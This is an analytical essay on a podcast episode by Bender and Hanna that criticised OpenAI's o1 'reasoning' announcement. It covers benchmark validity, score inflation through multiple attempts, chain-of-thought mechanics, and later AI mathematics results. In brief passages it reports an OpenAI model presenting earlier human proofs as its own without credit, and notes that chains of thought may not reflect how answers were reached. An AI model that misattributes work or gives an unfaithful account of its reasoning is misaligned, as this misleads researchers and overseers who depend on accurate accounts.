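# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on OpenAI's o1: the 2024 episode "OpenAI's Ridiculous 'Reasoning'" and its arguments

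## The episode and the announcement it criticises

*OpenAI's Ridiculous 'Reasoning'* (2024) is an episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, hosted by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna. They recorded it on 28 October 2024 and spent most of the hour on the web post in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced its language model o1 six weeks earlier. OpenAI presented o1 as a model that thinks before it answers. Bender and Hanna replied that it neither thinks nor reasons, that the exam scores in the post do not measure what OpenAI said they measure, and that the text o1 generates before answering is not a view into a mind.

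The hosts often treat three questions as one: what the model can do, how it does it, and what words should describe it. These questions are separate, since someone can accept that o1 solved hard exam problems but think "reasoning" is the wrong name for how it did so, or accept the name but distrust the scores.

### The hosts and their show

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she runs the computational linguistics programme. Hanna is a sociologist and the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose website carries the show's past episodes. Many people know Bender's work through the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others about the dangers of large language models. A stochastic parrot strings words together convincingly, by probability, without understanding them. Bender told KQED's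 *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in an interview that she wanted the phrase to make vivid why text from a system that repeatedly computes a likely next word differs from text by people with something to communicate. She held this view well before o1 existed, and much of the episode applies it to that model.

The show streams live on video and is later released as a podcast. The hosts put a document on the screen and read it aloud, stopping to comment. They also read out the good jokes that viewers type in the chat. According to DAIR's listing, the first three episodes covered one long essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president. Later targets included the safety documentation for GPT-4, a Senate working group's report and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

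Hanna opens the o1 episode by promising "catharsis", and KQED fairly describes the show as "satirical". The hosts comment on the page as they scroll through it, so a serious point about method may get one sentence and be followed by a joke about cats. They sometimes drop an argument and return to it twenty minutes later, so anyone who wants to assess their case has to piece it together first.

The podcast led to a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025, and was still running in November 2026. The episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, recorded on 16 November 2026, discussed the Democratic Party's relations with the technology industry after the US elections. A few months earlier, Bender and Hanna had used the show to challenge a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world was already in "the Singularity".

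### What OpenAI announced

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate an answer, the model computes a likely next token, the software appends it to the text so far, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. Bender described such a model to KQED in similar terms, as a system for modelling which bits of words go with which other bits of words. The dispute is over whether this process can amount to reasoning.

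Reinforcement learning is another kind of training. The model generates outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires a way to score outputs, but no one has to write out the correct output in advance.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. If a user asks for the price of 17 items at $24 each, a model might first generate "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", so that both figures are in its input when it generates the total. Chain of thought began as a prompting trick: users added an instruction such as "think step by step" and got better answers. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison suggested in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that o1 could be seen as a specialised extension of that trick. He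 explained that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce long chains of thought without such an instruction. The industry calls models of this kind "reasoning models", a term used here without taking a position on whether they reason.

Test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer, rather than to train the model. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does running the model many times on the same question.

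With those terms in hand, the announcement is fairly easy to state. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which appeared on 12 September, the company described o1 as a language model that it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more training and also with more test-time compute. It made three broad sorts of claim:

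- On exams, it set o1's results in mathematics, programming and science beside those of strong students and of people with PhDs.
- On thinking, it compared the chain of thought to the way "a human may think for a long time" over a difficult question. It wrote that o1 learns to correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones and to change approach when one fails.
- On safety, it wrote that the chain of thought had made the model better at keeping to OpenAI's rules and might let staff watch for signs of trouble, though users would see only a summary of it.

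That day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. In a product post of the same date, OpenAI (2024) described the scores of the stronger o1 as evaluations for "the next update, currently in development". ChatGPT subscribers could send o1-preview 30 messages a week, and OpenAI raised the limit to 50 within days. Willison noted that programmers could use o1-preview through OpenAI's API, the interface by which software calls the model, only if they had already spent at least $1,000 there. The preview could not browse the web or accept files, and OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o, its existing general model, would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. The earliest API version of o1 listed on OpenAI's *o1* model page is dated 17 December 2024, seven weeks after the episode. So when Bender and Hanna went through the headline scores,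 they were mostly discussing a model that their listeners could not yet try.

Listeners also cannot easily try o1 now. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, o1-preview left the API on 28 July 2025. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down o1 on 23 October, and by November o1 was no longer on its list of models awaiting shutdown. Outsiders who want evidence about o1 therefore depend largely on tests that people ran while it was available. OpenAI's November 2026 documentation still describes models that, like o1, generate hidden "reasoning tokens" before they respond, and it recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work that needs such a model.

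### Why the hosts object to the language

Bender gave the purpose of the hour in its first minutes. When large companies describe language models as thinking and reasoning, she said, it gets harder "to see these mathy maths for what they are" and to push back on inappropriate uses of them. ("Mathy maths" is the hosts' mocking name for what others call AI.)

She explained that argument more fully in the later KQED interview. A sentence such as "AI needs lots of data" leaves out the people who are gathering the data to build something. As a result, nobody seems accountable, and the system sounds more impressive than it is. Employers and public bodies then buy it for work it should not do, such as deciding which patients a clinic sees first or standing in for a defendant's lawyer. During the episode, Hanna added a second worry, that likening a chain of thought to the steps of human reasoning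 devalues human reasoning.

The hosts offer no evidence in the episode that wording has these effects on readers and buyers. The claim is plausible, but it is separate from the claim that the wording is false, because misleading wording can be harmless and even accurate wording can help sell a bad product.

The hosts are right that OpenAI had a choice of words. In its report on the day of the launch, Fortune (2024) wrote that o1 was designed to "spend more time computing the answer", where OpenAI's product post says "spend more time thinking". Readers learn just as much about what the software does from Fortune's wording.

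Bender also distinguished the show from "doomers", her term for people who take AI companies' statements seriously and fear that advanced AI will bring disaster or human extinction. She said that o1 would be the stuff of nightmares for them if OpenAI's description of it were true, which she does not believe. In the KQED interview she went further and called doomers and enthusiasts two sides of the same coin, since both believe that AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about how it will turn out. This helps explain the hosts' impatience with the safety passages in OpenAI's post, which Hanna guessed the company had written to appeal to safety-minded investors.

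### The hour in order

Bender first noted that OpenAI's post came with a list of contributors, as a research paper would, but no paper. In the opening paragraphs, she rejected the words "thinks", "learns" and "teaches" each time they came up. Hanna objected to the two charts of accuracy against computing power because the horizontal axis had no numbers. Bender added that the axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of computation, and steady gains soon require far more of it. The hosts' main complaint about the exams was that nobody had shown that tests for people measure the same thing in a machine.

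They also looked at the paper behind one of those tests, GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. They discussed at length how the researchers had recruited their experts through the freelancing site Upwork, and what a "highly skilled non-expert" might be.

Bender and Hanna then returned to the post and reached the chain of thought, which Bender took to be the supposed innovation. To find out what the software was doing, she opened a third document, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation headed "How reasoning works". She was disappointed to find one diagram and a good deal of advice on how customers could avoid large bills. OpenAI has since rewritten the page, but the passage Hanna read aloud survives in a reply to jarrelscy1 in *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, a thread on the company's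 developer forum. Bender filled the gaps with her own account of the mechanism, which she acknowledged was a guess.

The hosts then looked at two of OpenAI's sample outputs and joked about a programming contest in which OpenAI, in one variant, allowed its model 10,000 submissions per problem. They also pointed out that OpenAI had published a chart showing which model's answers people preferred without saying how many people were asked.

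The hosts discussed the announcement's safety passages last. Bender doubted that OpenAI's in-house policies could represent "human values and principles", and both hosts found OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the chain of thought absurd.

The episode ended with "Fresh AI Hell", a regular news round-up, in which the hosts criticised an "AI Hype Index" from *MIT Technology Review* for plotting unlike things on the same two axes. They also welcomed, with reservations, guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that required employers to get workers' consent before buying surveillance-based reports on them.

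### What the hosts left unread

OpenAI had published several of o1-preview's chains of thought in full as its main evidence. Bender declined to go through them, saying she was not interested in reading the output of a "synthetic text extruding machine". The hosts opened only two samples, a short programming task and a request for an essay about poisons. Hanna, the more curious of the two, thought the programming sample read like Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Bender saw a template in it. Both are reasonable first impressions, but two samples are weak evidence of what the chains of thought contain, and a listener might have looked in the skipped ones for the corrections and changes of approach that OpenAI described.

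They also skipped the system card, the document with the detailed results of OpenAI's safety tests. "I ain't reading all that," Hanna said on opening it. The hosts did return to the scorecard at the top, which rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity and autonomous action, and medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Bender correctly recalled a policy that a rating at the third or fourth level would block release. In the December update of the card, OpenAI (2024) states that it may deploy only models that score "medium" or below with safeguards in place.

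Bender's complaint about the scorecard drew on her work on standards for documenting datasets. She wanted to know where the training data came from, whom it represented and whether those people had been paid, none of which was in the scorecard's row of risk ratings. The objection holds whether or not she read the rest of the card. Hanna's remark that the card seemed even more useless than GPT-4's is weaker, because she made it while declining to go into the document.

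The hosts ran no tests of o1-preview during the episode, although it had been on sale for six weeks. They drew their evidence about the model from what OpenAI wrote, the GPQA paper and their general knowledge of how language models work. That evidence is enough to show where OpenAI claims more than its post supports, but it is much less useful for finding out what the model could do.

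## What exam and benchmark scores show about a model

Bender and Hanna did not accuse OpenAI of inventing o1's exam scores. They argued that the scores were evidence of much less than OpenAI suggested. Bender's argument took only a few sentences and has three steps:

1. People write exams to grade or certify other people, and whatever evidence there is that an exam works comes from people.
2. Nobody has shown that the same exam measures the same ability in a language model.
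3. So a model that outscores people with PhDs has not thereby shown the ability that a PhD certifies.

The second step concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A good mark on a driving theory test, for example, predicts a little about a person's driving, because people who know their stopping distances have usually spent some time in a car. A program that looks up stopping distances in a table could get the same mark, but that would predict nothing about its driving. The argument shows only that a model's score does not establish whether the model has the ability, not that the model lacks it.

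Both hosts had made a version of this case in a 2021 paper with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Denton. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* criticised tests that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Its main examples were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world and finds an arbitrary set of rooms, including one for carrots. The paper argued that benchmarks for "language understanding" were similarly arbitrary, because researchers had assembled them from whatever tasks were available, without a theory of the ability. It accepted that benchmarks can be useful, as when a speech recognition test reflects how people will use the recogniser. Bender made the same distinction in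 the episode, saying that someone with a particular task can build a benchmark for it and compare ways of doing it.

The second step is fairly well supported, though "nobody" is too strong. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is AIME, the mathematics exam in OpenAI's post. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

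In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks' labels are accurate. If they are, tests of "reasoning" should rank models in a similar order to one another and in a different order from tests of "knowledge". The reasoning tests did agree with one another, but they agreed about as well with the knowledge tests. A high score on a benchmark that OpenAI calls "reasoning-heavy" may therefore not be evidence of reasoning in particular. The results also count against the view that benchmarks measure nothing, because tests by different authors broadly agree on which models are better. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general dimension of ability may drive scores across many tests.

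### GPQA Diamond

The hosts spent longest on GPQA Diamond, the test behind OpenAI's claim about PhDs. According to the GPQA paper, which the hosts read from, 61 Upwork contractors wrote and checked the questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's own field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending an average of over half an hour per question with free use of the web. Diamond, the strictest subset, contains the 198 questions on which both expert checkers agreed and at most one of three non-experts chose the right answer.

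Hanna thought it bizarre to check questions with people who lack the expertise, and wondered what sort of PhD holder keeps up a high rating on Upwork. But the outsiders help identify poor questions, because a chemistry question that a clever physicist can answer with a search engine is a poor test of chemistry. The research group Epoch AI has defended GPQA on these grounds, as an unusually expensive benchmark in which experts tried one another's questions. OpenAI also compared o1 with PhD experts it had recruited itself, not with the freelancers. Those experts scored 69.7%, which o1 beat, but OpenAI's post did not say how many there were.

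Hanna read aloud a number that could have helped her case. In the GPQA paper, experts scored 81% on the Diamond questions. That figure is inflated because the experts' agreement helped decide which questions were included. Still, o1's 77.3% is below that score and above the score of another group of experts, so whether o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" depends on which experts took the test.

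Bender's complaint about multiple choice also has support. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question, by using clues in the options. When the researchers removed the options and graded free-form answers, the rankings of several models changed significantly.

The hosts went wrong when they read the chart. Hanna gave the scores as 56% for GPT-4o, 78.3% for o1-preview and 78% for o1, which she called "slightly worse". Those are majority votes: the model answers each question 64 times, and OpenAI grades the most common answer. Single-sample accuracy, where the model answers once, is closer to what a person does in an exam. On that measure o1 was four points better than o1-preview. OpenAI printed both sets of figures in an appendix (all in per cent):

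| Model | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 73.3 | 78.3 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

In Hanna's defence, OpenAI's majority-vote figures look wrong. The appendix gives scores by subject, which fit a test with 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions. Weighting the subject scores by those counts reproduces the other four overall GPQA figures, but it gives 74.2% for o1-preview's majority vote and 78.3% for o1's. If the subject scores are right, o1 was ahead on both measures and Hanna read out a misprint. Even as printed, the gap she noticed amounts to less than one question out of 198.

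o1's scores also differed widely by subject, which an average would not show. With one answer per question, it got 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry.

OpenAI wrote that the results do not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Bender read this caveat out, but objected that PhD students do not spend their time on multiple-choice exams. They learn how to come up with a research question and find a suitable method, she said. She is right about PhDs, but OpenAI had already conceded most of the third step of her argument. Her objection applies better to the opening of the post, where OpenAI compares o1 with PhDs without the caveat.

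### One attempt or a thousand

The hosts missed a point about AIME that supports their case. OpenAI's claim that o1 "places among the top 500 students" in the country rests on a score of 13.9 out of 15. To get that score, OpenAI had the model generate 1,000 solutions to each problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them. When OpenAI instead took the most common answer from 64 solutions, o1 averaged 12.5. With one solution per problem, as a student would submit, it averaged 11.1, and OpenAI did not say where that would have placed it. The o1-preview model that customers could use in October 2024 solved fewer than 7 of the 15 problems on a single try.

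The 13.9 is still a real result, because this kind of scoring function does not need the answer key. But it comes from o1 combined with a scorer, using about a thousand times the computation of a single attempt.

OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. "I too would like to have 10,000 submissions per every exam," Hanna said. The joke is fair, because with that many submissions the contest's own marking picks out the programs that work. The higher score shows that the model could generate good programs, while the score under the real limit also depended on the system's ability to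 select them. Bender guessed correctly that OpenAI had hard-coded part of the selection. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a hand-designed procedure that grouped candidate programs by their outputs on test inputs and then ranked the groups.

OpenAI reported in the same paper that its next model, o3, no longer needed the procedure or the extra submissions. It scored 395.64 on the same six problems with 50 submissions each, and a gold medal required about 360 of 600 points. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, generating 1,024 attempts per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. It wrote that the contest took place after the model's training data ended, and that a search of that data had not found the problems. These are still not quite "the same conditions", because a student cannot draft a thousand programs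 in ten hours, but OpenAI had eliminated the part the hosts laughed at within four months of the episode.

They were also puzzled to find Elo, the chess rating, in the results for Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. Elo rates competitors by their results against one another, so it suits any regular contest. OpenAI simulated recent contests, allowing ten submissions, and estimated o1's rating at 1,673, above 89% of competitors.

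### The axis without numbers

OpenAI left the numbers off the logarithmic axes of its charts, so readers can't tell how much more computation each gain in score required. Suppose a model scores 40% with one unit of computation and gains ten points at each mark along the axis. To reach 70%, it would need 1,000 units if each mark stands for a tenfold increase in computation but only eight if each mark stands for a doubling, and without numbers the two charts would look identical.

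So Hanna was right that OpenAI had left out the cost of the improvement, but that omission does not make the improvement small or unreal. Bender remarked that gains which need a logarithmic axis are "not super impressive". Whether such gains are impressive depends on what each step costs, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

In *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, Bender and Hanna (2025) discussed the results of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The model scored 75.7% within the organisers' limit on computation and 87.5% with 172 times as much. The hosts again asked what the test measured. Bender said that serious work would either show that a system is safe and effective for a particular task or establish construct validity, and that the organisers had done neither. She also objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.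 That is a fair reason to doubt that the kind of task was unfamiliar to the model, though the organisers scored it on a separate set of puzzles.

In the same episode, Bender said that benchmarks become saturated, with models' scores bunched near the top, because they are not effectively measuring anything. This goes too far, because a spelling test that the whole class passes may still have measured spelling well, even though it no longer separates the pupils. Epoch AI saw a big jump in scores on the GPQA benchmark around o1 and dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after the test came out. When the testing company Vals AI retired the test, the best score on its *GPQA Diamond* page was 95.45%. Exaggeration by developers doesn't explain the rise, since Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to those from its independent runs.

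### Open problems as a test

Bender's account of a PhD suggests giving a model a question that nobody has answered, which is a harder test than any of these. Construct validity matters little here, because mathematicians want a proof of an open conjecture for itself, whereas an exam answer stands in for some wider ability. They can also check the proof no matter who or what wrote it.

One early claim of this sort was embarrassing. In October 2025 OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact the model had found existing answers on the internet, as Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Models have since produced the real thing many times:

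- In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- Around the start of August OpenAI released ten more results, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One was the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, a central question in group theory. Each came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.
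- In September an OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This was one of the Millennium Prize problems.
- In October OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). They included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof stunned leading mathematicians.

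These models can do research as well as pass tests, at least in mathematics, so anyone who concluded otherwise from the episode was wrong. Whether the models reason is a separate question. In the January 2025 episode, Hanna described the mathematician Terence Tao as engrossed in "LLM nonsense", and Bender called his interest "super disappointing". Tao's interest now looks better founded than their dismissal.

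The results are much weaker evidence for the scores of 2024. Later models found these proofs, and a proof from 2026 cannot establish what a multiple-choice test measured two years earlier. Research results did follow the rise in scores, which is slight evidence in the exams' favour, but this is only one series of models, and much else changed over the same period. Much of what Bender listed is also missing from the results, since people chose problems for the models and helped to prepare the August manuscripts. Mathematics also has the advantage that a program can check the answer, but a proof checker cannot check the experiments that make up much of the work for a PhD in biology or chemistry.

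Lists of successes also leave out the failures. When the ten results appeared, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI said it had given a model about 4,000 problems, and it published 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about one in eleven. The Straits Times reported that some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal. The rate matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on such a model. It has much less bearing on whether a given theorem is true, and research, unlike the olympiad, doesn't limit the number of attempts.

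### Credit and correctness

The hosts briefly discussed the ten August results near the end of *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), an episode recorded on 10 August. Bender read from Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. She said OpenAI had claimed there had been no progress on these problems for a decade, while its solutions combined recent work by people without citing it. She recommended the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI and how their field does research. Neither host disputed that the proofs were correct or discussed what they meant for the argument about PhDs.

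The complaint about credit is serious. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the model presented this argument as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said that the key step on non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He blamed OpenAI's publicity more than its mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, so Bender's summary was somewhat too sweeping. There had been a similar complaint after the unit-distance result in May. A mathematician told the magazine, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that she and others had recognised very similar ideas in earlier work that went uncredited. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of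 that work.

OpenAI changed its statement that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make "small updates" to the paper that week. This reply addresses correctness, which the Lean versions already strongly support, but hardly addresses Miller's charge of misconduct. The company's own page discusses attribution, but mainly to argue that nobody should claim human authorship of an AI-generated proof.

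Missing citations make it harder to judge how large a step the model took, because a proof that joins two recent ideas is a smaller advance than one that starts from nothing. They do not make the theorem false. Mathematicians also make discoveries by joining existing ideas. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the non-sofic result "creative and at the same time elementary".

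## Whether o1 can be said to think or reason

Bender objects to the word "thinking" throughout the episode, for two reasons. First, o1 generates text and feedback in training shifts the probabilities of that text, which in her view is neither thinking nor learning. Second, she argues that calling the process "reasoning" misleads the public and, as Hanna said, devalues what it means for humans to reason.

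The argument about words can hold even if the argument from mechanism fails. If a philosopher found a good definition of reasoning that covered o1, a hospital manager might still hear that the software "reasons", assume it would notice when a problem was beyond its abilities, and stop checking its output.

### How o1 handles a question

Bender worked out most of the mechanism correctly from one diagram in OpenAI's documentation. Suppose a user asks o1 which day falls 100 days after a Tuesday, and then which day falls 100 days after that:

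1. The model receives the first question as input.
2. It generates reasoning tokens, OpenAI's name for the tokens of the hidden chain of thought. They might work out that 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days.
3. With the question and all of those tokens in its input, the model generates the visible answer, "Thursday".
4. OpenAI's software discards the reasoning tokens.
5. For the second question, the input is the first question, the answer "Thursday" and the new question. The "2 days" has gone, so the model has to work it out again to reach "Saturday".

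On OpenAI's forum, jarrelscy1 asked whether, for this reason, o1-preview might have to "rethink" a problem on the second turn. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and only its input text changes.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a later guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes the same arrangement with one exception. When a model calls outside software, OpenAI recommends that developers pass the reasoning tokens back so that the model can continue from them. Bender was also right about billing. Customers pay for reasoning tokens as output, and a request that reaches its token limit too early can cost money without returning any visible output. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens.

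### Bender's guesses about the training

Bender also made three guesses about where the chain of thought comes from. OpenAI has published little that would confirm or refute them, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1. R1 is evidence of one way to build such a model, though OpenAI may have built o1 differently.

Her safest guess was that o1 was trained with feedback, since OpenAI's post mentions reinforcement learning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* how this worked for R1. The model generated many attempts at problems, each with some intermediate text and an answer, and a program checked the answers. If two out of ten answers are correct, the training algorithm favours all the text in those two attempts, including any mistakes that didn't make the answer wrong.

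Bender's summary, that feedback is "just shifting probabilities in some direction", is accurate but incomplete. She conflated training with what people see in a demonstration. When a customer asks o1 a question, nobody scores the chain of thought, so no feedback shifts the probabilities.

Her guess that OpenAI adds a hidden instruction such as "show your reasoning" is less certain. OpenAI has not described one, and an instruction alone would not explain much, because users had been adding "think step by step" to their prompts since 2022. But DeepSeek did something similar when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. It put each question inside a short text stating that the assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers.

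Her guess about templates is the hardest to judge. The programming sample had tidy parts such as "constraints" and "implementation steps", and she suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to include them. DeepSeek's experience suggests that such training isn't necessary. It rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for marking off its intermediate text, regardless of that text's content. But the text often mixed English and Chinese, and Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to reduce the mixing in the released R1, so developers can shape the style of a chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that it had built its own policies into o1's chain of thought, but did not say whether it had done anything similar for programming.

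### From mechanism to "not thinking"

Bender's description of the mechanism is mostly right, but her conclusion also requires the premise that nothing that works this way could think or learn. A pocket calculator adds by switching voltages. This example shows that a low-level description of a process cannot rule out a higher-level one, though it doesn't show that o1 reasons.

Bender's objection to "learning" is weaker than her objection to "thinking". Computer scientists have long used "learning" for any improvement in a program's performance that comes from data or feedback, and o1 learned in that sense, though not as a pupil does. Bender herself spoke of "machine learning" during the episode.

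The further premise comes from Bender's earlier work on form and meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Weil, in a magazine profile of Bender, calls their paper "the octopus paper" after its thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in one person's place. It can make small talk, but it cannot help when the other person asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender later added, in slides for a medical lecture, that babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone and need interaction.

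Current models readily generate sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor predictor of which questions they will answer badly. Bender can still say that readers supply the meaning. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports that she took that position in a debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, arguing that a chatbot makes sense to us because we are making sense of it.

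Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the argument in 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where they denied that a language model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. In a line-by-line reading of that passage, Salvaggio (2026) points out that it describes what the text rests on, not every part of a modern AI product. He finds the claim about the reader hardest to accept, because companies tune their models' output to an imagined reader. He also notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published clarifications in 2026, Bender in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and Mitchell in "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot".

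Someone doing a sum in their head is reasoning without intending to communicate anything, so a lack of communicative intent cannot show that o1 does not reason. Whether a model has some internal representation of the world is more relevant, and researchers have to investigate that by examining models.

Reinforcement learning complicates the argument too. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that predicting text is one stage of training, and that "stochastic parrot" described models from before the later stages mattered much. R1's later stages favoured answers that passed a check over answers that merely resembled human writing. Although such checks don't give a model any experience of bears, they add a source of information to training beyond the form of the text.

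Bender sometimes claims more than the argument supports. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand tries, while o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each. She was right if she meant that nothing in the mechanism guarantees a true answer, but random guessing would not produce that score.

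### Three meanings of "reasoning"

People who disagree about whether o1 reasons often mean different things by "reasoning". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. If a written argument is enough, the models that have since proved open conjectures meet this standard, because a proof consists of such steps. o1's exam scores are weaker evidence, since OpenAI's graders checked its final answers. The standard is harder to meet if the model must also have reached its conclusion through the steps in its chain of thought, because training that rewards only the answer does not ensure that it did.

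A more practical standard is whether a model can apply a procedure reliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want this from an AI system whether or not they call it reasoning. A model could meet this standard on short problems and fail it on long ones, so how well o1 or any successor meets it would be a matter of degree.

Bender leans towards a third view, that reasoning requires an embodied mind that uses language meaningfully. When a viewer suggested that o1's makers do not believe the mind is embodied "in any meaningful way", she agreed. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, similarly describe thinking as made up of "iterative, grounded processes" and contrast these with statistical pattern-matching. On this view, o1 does not reason, and neither will any successor that is only a language model, even if it can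 prove theorems.

That position is coherent, and some people hold that bodily experience matters even in mathematics. But if no performance could count as reasoning, then saying that o1 does not reason implies nothing about how well it performs, and the hosts cannot use it as a reason to expect o1 to fail.

The word "understanding" raises the same problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of understanding. She says a chatbot can generate a coherent short story and then fail oddly on questions about it. This is a reason to test several abilities separately, whatever they are called.

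### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested whether reasoning models apply procedures reliably. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

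The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point the models also generated less intermediate text, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The researchers tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among other models, but not the full o1.

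Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the same month. Lawsen's best point was that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that writing out thousands of moves runs into output limits, and that models did much better when asked for a program to generate the moves. Output limits cannot explain all the failures, since some models went wrong well before reaching them.

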